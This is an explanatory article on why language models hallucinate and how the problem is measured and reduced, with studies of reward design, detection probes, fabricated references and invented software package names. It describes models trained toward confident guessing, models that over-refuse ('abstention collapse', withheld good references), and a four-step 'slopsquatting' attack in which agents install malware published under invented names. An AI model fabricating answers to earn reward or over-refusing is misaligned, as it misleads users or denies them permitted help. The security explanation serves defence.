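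The most important caveat from Kalai and colleagues is that people rarely state a penalty for errors when they use a chatbot. A test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to infer how much an error would matter. Success with an announced threshold doesn't show that it can. The researchers also ran the four models on default settings without adjusting for cost, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining also leaves no good place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1846", which may be what the user needs.

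### Raters and reward models

Human feedback, like benchmarks, can reward guessing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If raters prefer a specific answer to an admission of ignorance, the chatbot will learn to give specific answers. A rater who has no time to look up a date may well prefer an invented one to "I don't know", because it looks more helpful.

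Kalai and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of such a preference. It comes from WildBench, the only one of their ten benchmarks that gives any credit for uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The models are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that language-model judges sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to math problems.

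However, OpenAI's preprint cites work in which human feedback and related methods reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The two findings are compatible because many raters will recognise a well-known myth but hardly any will spot a false page number. Feedback therefore probably works worst on the small details that models tend to invent.

### Rewarding abstention in training

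Teaching the model more facts is not a reliable alternative. OpenAI's preprint cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination rates at first but later raised them. Several groups have instead changed the reward, so that "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer.

One kind of reinforcement learning uses questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes those that scored above the average for that question more likely in future.

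*TruthRL* (2025) explains why the usual reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, fails to teach a model to abstain. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, three wrong and one "I don't know". All four score −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If an abstention scores 0 instead, the average is −0.75. The abstention is now above average and the errors are below it, so training shifts the model towards abstaining.

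In *TruthRL*'s experiments, the three-way reward steadily increased abstention on one group of questions but reduced it on another.

The reward in *TruthRL* is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1, so it favours answering when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty adjustable and arrives at the same threshold rule as Kalai and colleagues. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A penalty of zero, as in ordinary training, always favours answering. A general chatbot receives homework and medical questions from the same users, so a penalty fixed in training can't suit both. An open rubric would let one model handle both, but somebody would have to state how much a wrong answer matters.

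Developers can also adjust the incentive by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, the size of this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Developers can therefore choose how cautious to make a model, but they still have to give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

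Training a model to abstain can also make it decline too many questions. *KARL* (2026) describes this "abstention collapse" in models trained with a fixed three-way reward. Most of the questions that provide a training signal about abstention produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so the signal nearly always favours abstaining. If the habit spreads to questions the model could have answered, every attempt at them becomes "I don't know" and earns zero. Learning then stops because no attempt scores above the average, and the model never produces the right answer that would have earned a point. *KARL* proposes a reward that takes account of where the model's knowledge ends.

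Developers can also ask the model for a probability along with each answer and reward it for stating that probability accurately. A standard method deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average deduction is 0.24 if the model says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%. The model scores best on average by stating its actual chance of being right, and the user gets more information than a plain refusal would give.

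But accurate confidence does not prevent fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer, attach 0% confidence to each and have no calibration error. Some users would ignore the warning and use the answers. Training that rewards accurate confidence must therefore also reward correct answers, and the product still needs a rule for when to withhold a doubtful one.

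### Where current models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently, publishes a useful public comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with abstentions counting as zero. This is the L = 1 rule multiplied by 100.

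Models have improved quickly on this measure. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in the original paper, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13, at a time when only four of 40 models had positive scores, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. In October, the company released a new version with 3,000 questions, without the ones that had become too easy. Its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, and most models score lower on it, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54.

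Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. The formula is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one.

*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together with Gemini's main score of 13, its rate implies that it got about 41% of the questions wrong, not 88%. It got about 54% right and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 5% or so. Gemini answered more questions correctly than its rivals but almost never declined to answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis also listed different models as best on accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5.5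 was the most accurate, at 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the October version, with 68% right and a main score of 46. By the same arithmetic, it gets about 22% of all questions wrong, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its main score implies that it gets about 59% of questions right and just under 5% wrong, and leaves more than a third without a full answer.

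Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. At a penalty of L = 3, Fable 5.1 would score close to zero and Carbon about 0.45, although neither model is told to expect such a penalty on the benchmark.

A low hallucination rate on its own is a poor reason to choose a model, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October version, at 4%, but its main score is no higher than 46. Together, these figures imply that it fully answers at most about half the questions. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%.

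Artificial Analysis has also partly adopted the reform that Kalai and colleagues want, by building a penalty for guessing into its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the ranking, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results raises its total by guessing once more only if the guess has a better than 58% chance of being right, which is a little stricter than a penalty of L = 1. But another 10% of the ranking comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning that counts only right answers, so a wild guess on it can't lower the score.

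## Can a model tell that it is guessing?

A penalty for wrong answers can help only if guesses differ detectably from answers the model has learned. Researchers have looked for this difference in the numbers inside the model, in how much its answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, and in the confidence it states when asked.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers search these lists for "features", patterns that appear when the text has a particular property. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right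 and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

Some features were active almost only for one group. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men". The same features worked for all four kinds of name and were clearest in the middle layers.

These features also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma chatbot, it declined almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

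Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which has only been pretrained, yet the same features control refusals in the chatbot. Post-training therefore seems to have connected "I don't know" to a signal that already existed. That is encouraging for methods that reward abstention, because they don't have to create the signal.

The signal is much weaker among the questions a model does answer. For those a Gemma chatbot attempted, the best general feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC, the usual score for detectors, is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

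### How a half-familiar name leads to an invention

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now fairly old model from Anthropic, appears to decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. The name Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

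The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to name a paper. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

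The switch probably responds to whether the model recognizes the name, rather than whether it knows the particular fact requested. The model recognizes Michael Jordan's name and also knows that he played basketball. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal, but the model had no firm link between him and a paper, so it gave a plausible one. If this is right, a model may be more likely to invent a paper for a moderately well-known scholar than for one it has never encountered.

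The evidence for this comes from a few prompts on one model. The researchers also had to change the features much more than ordinary text does, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because they discarded the half-familiar names.

### Probes that flag inventions as the model writes

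A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers in those states and converts it into a probability. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to give every token a risk score, so that a system could flag an invented name, date or citation as it appeared. To get labelled examples for training, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such detail in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

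A simple probe detected invented details in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also makes small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, and it caught 72% of invented details when set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones.

If an answer contained 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, the probe would flag about seven of the invented ones and about nine of the 90 genuine ones. More than half of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for a commercial product. They also tried stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. Reducing errors by a useful amount this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

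Obeso and colleagues' probes target invented things, so false connections between real things are hard to catch. The researchers name this as the main limitation of their approach. In the Karpathy answer, for example, the author and the paper are both real, and only the connection between them is false.

Running a probe takes very little time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 1 to 7 milliseconds for its probes, compared with 4.3 seconds for the model to write the answer. A probe on one model can also check text written by another. Obeso and colleagues found that doing this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate "observer" model throughout, so it can check text from closed models. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40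 on two models that hallucinated roughly 10% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem with better models because fewer of their answers contain real errors.

Published scores for detectors can also be misleading. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 methods on six sets of test questions and found that four of the sets include both the correct and the invented answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers, without using any information from the model, scored 0.98. On a set without this flaw, two kinds of trained probe still scored about 0.91, but methods that learn without labelled examples scored close to chance.

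On the remaining set, RAGTruth, no method did better than chance. RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to documents the model was given, which is a different problem from a gap in what the model learned. The result is a good reason not to rely on a probe to check a summary against its source. It doesn't refute Obeso and colleagues, whose models wrote their own answers without seeing the correct ones.

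### Disagreement between answers

Someone without access to a model's hidden states can compare its repeated answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues' answer-twice technique compares two answers. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method uses about ten and measures how much the answers disagree.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual element of chance in how it picks words.
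2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make this judgement. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.
3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning. The full method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the ten answers.
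4. Calculate the entropy, which is −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the question is when a small bridge opened, and the ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| It opened in 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| It opened in 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
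| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A score of 1.03 is about what a model would get by choosing evenly among 2.8 answers. Without grouping by meaning, "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" could count as different answers.

The score measures the risk of the question and doesn't identify the right answer, so 1931 may well be correct. Whoever runs the system has to choose the score above which it withholds an answer or sends it for checking.

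Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. Some of its mistakes come from the grouping step. Asked about the launch of a television service, Llama 2 answered "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly reported a confabulation.

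A simple probe did worse than semantic entropy in this study, but Obeso and colleagues found the reverse. Their semantic entropy baseline scored 0.71 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues trained their probe on 400 examples per question set, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples. Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to long answers, because each contains many claims. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had to split them into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to every question.

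If the model answers 1931 all ten times but the bridge opened in 1934, there is one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a correct answer, so the method misses learned misconceptions. An invention can also repeat if one guess is much more plausible than the rest. A model asked for a paper by a deep learning researcher may name the same famous paper every time, whereas its guesses at a birthday it hasn't learned will tend to differ because there are 365 dates to choose from.

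Rewording the question catches some repeated errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and settings for how the model picks words. If any version brought out the right answer, they concluded that the model had the fact but used it inconsistently, and called the error a "semantic illusion". If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called the error a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues, who also included Gal, used that word differently. Their example of confabulation was a drug question that a model sometimes answers correctly. Under the newer definition, that error would be a semantic illusion.

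Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two models. The detectors gave higher risk scores to answers that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors, so part of their apparent success comes from flagging answers in which the reader can already see the uncertainty. Errors that persisted through every rewording were the hardest to detect, and signals from inside the model were more informative about them than anything in the output.

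### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest test is to ask the model for its confidence along with the answer. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) gave early support for this idea. It found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. The models could also estimate "P(True)", the probability that an answer they had proposed was right. With training, they could estimate "P(IK)", the probability that they knew the answer, before proposing one, though these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

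P(True), as Farquhar and colleagues calculated it, is the probability the model gives to the reply "true". Many companies don't show their customers such probabilities, so most users can only ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations which found that these percentages were systematically too high, that the wording of the request had large effects, and that no way of asking worked best everywhere.

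Small models do particularly badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in the models it audited. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, got 16% of the questions right.

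The best large models are much better at telling when they are guessing. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. It scored the probabilities by their average squared error, called the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

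An accurate model can easily beat the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by saying "82.7%" every time, without distinguishing its good answers from its guesses. Its actual score is 28% lower than that. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 that saying "70.5%" every time would have given. One volunteer is a very small sample, but this person seems to have been considerably better than the model at telling good answers from guesses.

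How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Some questions had answers that no model could have learned, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. The stronger models usually gave their confidence as 25% on these, but they guessed right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them. But it was severely overconfident when asked for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. This resembles the Karpathy case, because the book is familiar even if the exact word is not. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues supplied four options for each question, so their results don't show how well a model would rate a citation it had made up itself.

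A model's stated confidence can be poor even when its hidden states contain a good estimate of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in the hidden states and stated confidence along another. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The stated confidence therefore barely reflects the better internal estimate. When the researchers read that estimate and adjusted the model so that its stated confidence matched, calibration improved in every model they tested.

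Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gemma 2. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names in the unknown group.

### Who can use each signal

| Signal | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Known-name features and probes on the model itself | Access to hidden states, and labelled examples for most good probes | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
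| A probe on a separate observer model | The finished text, an open model to read it, and a trained probe | A company or technical team checking text from any model |
| Semantic entropy, full version | About ten answers with their probabilities, and a model to group them | Developers, and customers whose supplier provides probabilities |
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | About ten answers and a way to group them | Anyone who can repeat the question |
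| Stated confidence | One extra question or instruction | Anyone |

The people with the least access to a model therefore have to rely on signals that miss confident, repeated errors. An ordinary user can roughly estimate semantic entropy by asking a question several times and comparing the answers. Starting a new conversation and rewording the question each time works best, because within the same conversation the model's first answer becomes part of the text it is continuing. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the user needs to check the detail elsewhere. Users still have to look up a citation even when it comes back the same every time.

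## Which details are invented most, and how predictable are they?

People who check a model's answers by hand rarely have time to look up everything, so it would help them to know which kinds of detail models tend to invent, which models do it most, and what the false details will be. Researchers know a good deal about which kinds of detail are invented and less about which models invent the most, but they can almost never predict what a false reference will look like. Invented names of software packages are more predictable, and attackers can exploit that.

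### The parts of a reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and worked without web search. The prompt required the paper's title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or a PubMed identifier, which are codes that each lead to one particular paper.

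The researchers searched four bibliographic indexes for every title. The table shows how they classified the 24,518 responses.

| Outcome | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No index lists a paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | The paper exists and an identifier in the response leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The paper exists but no identifier in the response leads to it | 12.0% |
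| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

Most of the verifiable references still contained an error. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the model gave the correct first author and then invented the co-authors. Overall, 14.9% of responses were correct in every field.

The co-author errors make sense given a model's training data. Writers usually refer to a paper by its first author and year, so the first author's name appears with the paper's topic far more often than the fifth author's does. Topaz and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the singleton-rate argument that models are least accurate on facts that appear rarely in training.

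The figures for journal and year slightly overstate accuracy because they cover only references whose title and identifier were right. Among the partial matches, the journal was right in 67.7% and the year in 65.0%. One model gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the PubMed identifier of an orthodontics paper.

The five models first released in 2026 did better. They fabricated 35.3% of their responses on average and got every field right in 31.8%. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 71.4% for Mistral Small.

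An ordinary user would probably see fewer fabrications than this, because many chatbots now search the web and people don't always ask for a full record. Also, in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may be no real paper that fits the sentence well. However, Topaz and colleagues didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so some of the 14.9% may be accurate references to the wrong paper.

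### Comparing models

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined to answer more than half the time. Excluding the refusals doubles its rate. The table shows the rates with and without refusals for the four models that fabricated least.

| Model | Fabricated, share of all responses | Declined | Fabricated, share of references given | Author list right, share of verifiable references |
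|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 78.7% |

Of the four models, Opus 4.8 is the least likely to answer a request with an invented reference. But when it does give a reference, that reference is more likely to be invented than one from any of the other three. An editor checking a finished reference list needs the second rate, which counts only references given, because refusals never reach the list.

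The answers Opus 4.8 gave were slightly less reliable than those of Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. This suggests that Opus 4.8 withheld good references in many of its refusals, because its remaining answers should have been unusually reliable if it had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented something. But the two models may know different things, and the figures for Opus 4.8 come from only 382 responses.

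A model with a low fabrication rate can still get other parts of the record wrong. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 produced verifiable references at similar rates, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses, but Sonnet 4.5 got every field right in only 19.9%, compared with 54.6% for Opus 4.6.

Size is a fairly good predictor of which models will do badly. When the study tested several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references. The rate of verifiable references was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Ministral 3B, the smallest Mistral model tested, fabricated 98.4% of its responses and produced no verifiable references.

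Release date is a less useful predictor of fabrication. GPT-4o, from May 2024, fabricated 35.9% of its responses, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, fabricated 36.4%. Knowing whether a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) doesn't help much either. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

### The same models on an easier task

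In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten mostly smaller models for important papers on 101 topics in four fields. Naser checked 69,557 citations against three databases and reported hallucination rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. Naser scored each citation out of 100 for how well it matched a real paper, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. More than half of these citations scored between 65 and 79, and in a sample of 75 from that range, a language model with web search judged 71 to be real papers. With the threshold at 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. These lower rates are probably closer to the share of cited papers that don't exist, because the higher ones include many real papers cited with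 distorted details.

Five models appear in both studies.

| Model | Topaz and colleagues, fabricated | Naser, below 80 | Naser, below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% |

GPT-4o-mini did about five times worse when it had to find a reference for a particular sentence. In Naser's audit, the models could choose which papers to name, and they chose famous ones. The median confirmed paper had from 359 to more than 1,100 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Some of Naser's prompts also supplied a list of real candidate papers, which made the task even easier.

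Haiku 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of the five models in Topaz and colleagues' biomedical study but the highest in Naser's study. Refusals explain part of the difference. Haiku declined 14.9% of Topaz and colleagues' prompts, whereas Naser, when asking for papers from memory, told models to list at least eight. But even without the refusals, Haiku's rate in the biomedical study was about 38%, still the lowest of the five. A model's rank on one kind of request is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

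Hallucination rates also varied by subject. Using the stricter threshold, Naser found rates of 26.6% for artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that training text contains much more about AI research than about structural engineering. That is plausible, but the databases may also cover structural engineering less well, in which case more of its real papers would count as hallucinated. In an experiment Naser cites, Linardon and colleagues compared subjects within a single field and found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations about major depression but 28–29% of those about less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

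All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent papers (a combined fabrication rate of 74.1%) than for the most influential ones (55.0%). Naser doesn't explain why both rates are so far above the overall rate of about 42%. The prompts with candidate lists may account for some of that gap. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

The audit also included 3,030 responses to prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic and explicitly told the models not to cite papers. None of the responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes fabrication, but the result mostly shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show how often a model includes a false reference when the prompt doesn't mention references.

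### Spotting a false reference without looking it up

Agreement between models was the best sign in Naser's audit that a paper was real. The databases confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, but 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. Repetition by one model was nearly as informative. Among titles that appeared in just one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

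These results may overstate how well the method works. If they include the prompts with candidate lists, the models could agree by copying from the same list of real papers. The method also discards some real references, since about one in six titles that only one model gave was real.

Naser also trained a classifier to identify false citations from their text alone. It achieved an AUROC of 0.88, and averaged 0.83 on citations from models that were not in its training data. False citations tended to have fewer authors, rarely included "et al." and had slightly more recent dates. But authors and year made up 40 of the 100 points that determined which citations counted as false, so the classifier may have partly learned the scoring rule.

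### Package names that come back

A software package is ready-made code that programmers can add to their own programs. Python programmers usually get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. They install a package with a single command that includes its name. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

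Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025), had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

To see whether the inventions were random, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Restricting the models to more likely words didn't make them invent names less often overall. Many of the false names therefore seem to be the model's most probable answer, not an unlucky random choice.

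This repetition makes an attack possible:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which of the packages it names don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes malicious code under one of those names.
3. A programmer asks the model a similar question and gets the same name.
4. The programmer, or an AI agent working on the programmer's behalf, installs the package, and the malicious code runs.

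In an attack that security researchers call "slopsquatting", someone publishes a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models repeatedly suggested a non-existent package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. According to the security company Aikido, Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

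An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026, 237 code repositories referred to react-codeshift, a package that nobody had published, according to *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* by Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido. The name appears to combine those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and people had copied it from one set of instructions for AI agents to another. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could, and downloads began even though the package was empty. Attackers can abuse other names that coding assistants invent in the same way, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026).

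*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models and gives the best current figures. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. All five models had 104 invented names in common. An earlier version of the paper gave 127, but a check against the live registries showed that some were not inventions. Several came from correct code in which a package's internal name differs from the one used to install it.

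Within roughly six months, people had registered real packages under about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for most of that time, but names on it were no more likely to be registered than the rest. The groups were small, so this rules out only a large effect from the list being public. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

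Checking whether a package name exists in the registry is a weak defence, because an invented name passes as soon as somebody registers it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Giving the model real package information before it answers helps more, but not enough. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this lowered the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

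### Why references don't seem to repeat

Topaz and colleagues compared the models' answers with the false references that originally appeared in 50 of the passages and found little resemblance. Average title similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched. This seems to conflict with the finding that 43% of false package names reappeared every time.

Most of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Spracklen and colleagues gave the same prompt to the same model repeatedly. Topaz and colleagues examined published references, which came from unknown tools and prompts, so they were in effect testing whether different models invent the same thing. Different models seldom invent the same package name either, since 81% of the false names in Spracklen and colleagues' study each came from only one of the 16 models.

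Longer inventions are probably also less likely to be repeated. If a model has an 80% chance of choosing the same word at each step, it will repeat a two-word package name 64% of the time but a ten-word title only 11% of the time. Package names also follow conventions that make some guesses much more likely than others. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one character away from a registered package. Some of those near matches must be coincidences, since the registries contain millions of names, but shared naming habits and shared training text would both lead different models to the same mistake.

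Naser's finding that repeated references are usually real can be true even if some invented package names appear every time. Suppose a model names 100 packages, five of them invented, and that 90 of the real names and two of the invented ones appear on every attempt. About 98% of the repeated names are real, but a check that accepts repeated names would still let through two of the five invented ones, and those are the ones an attacker would want.

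Nobody has yet settled how often a model repeats its own false references. Topaz and colleagues ran their prompts more than once, so they could have counted how often the same false title appeared for the same passage, but they don't report a count.

### Signs of risk

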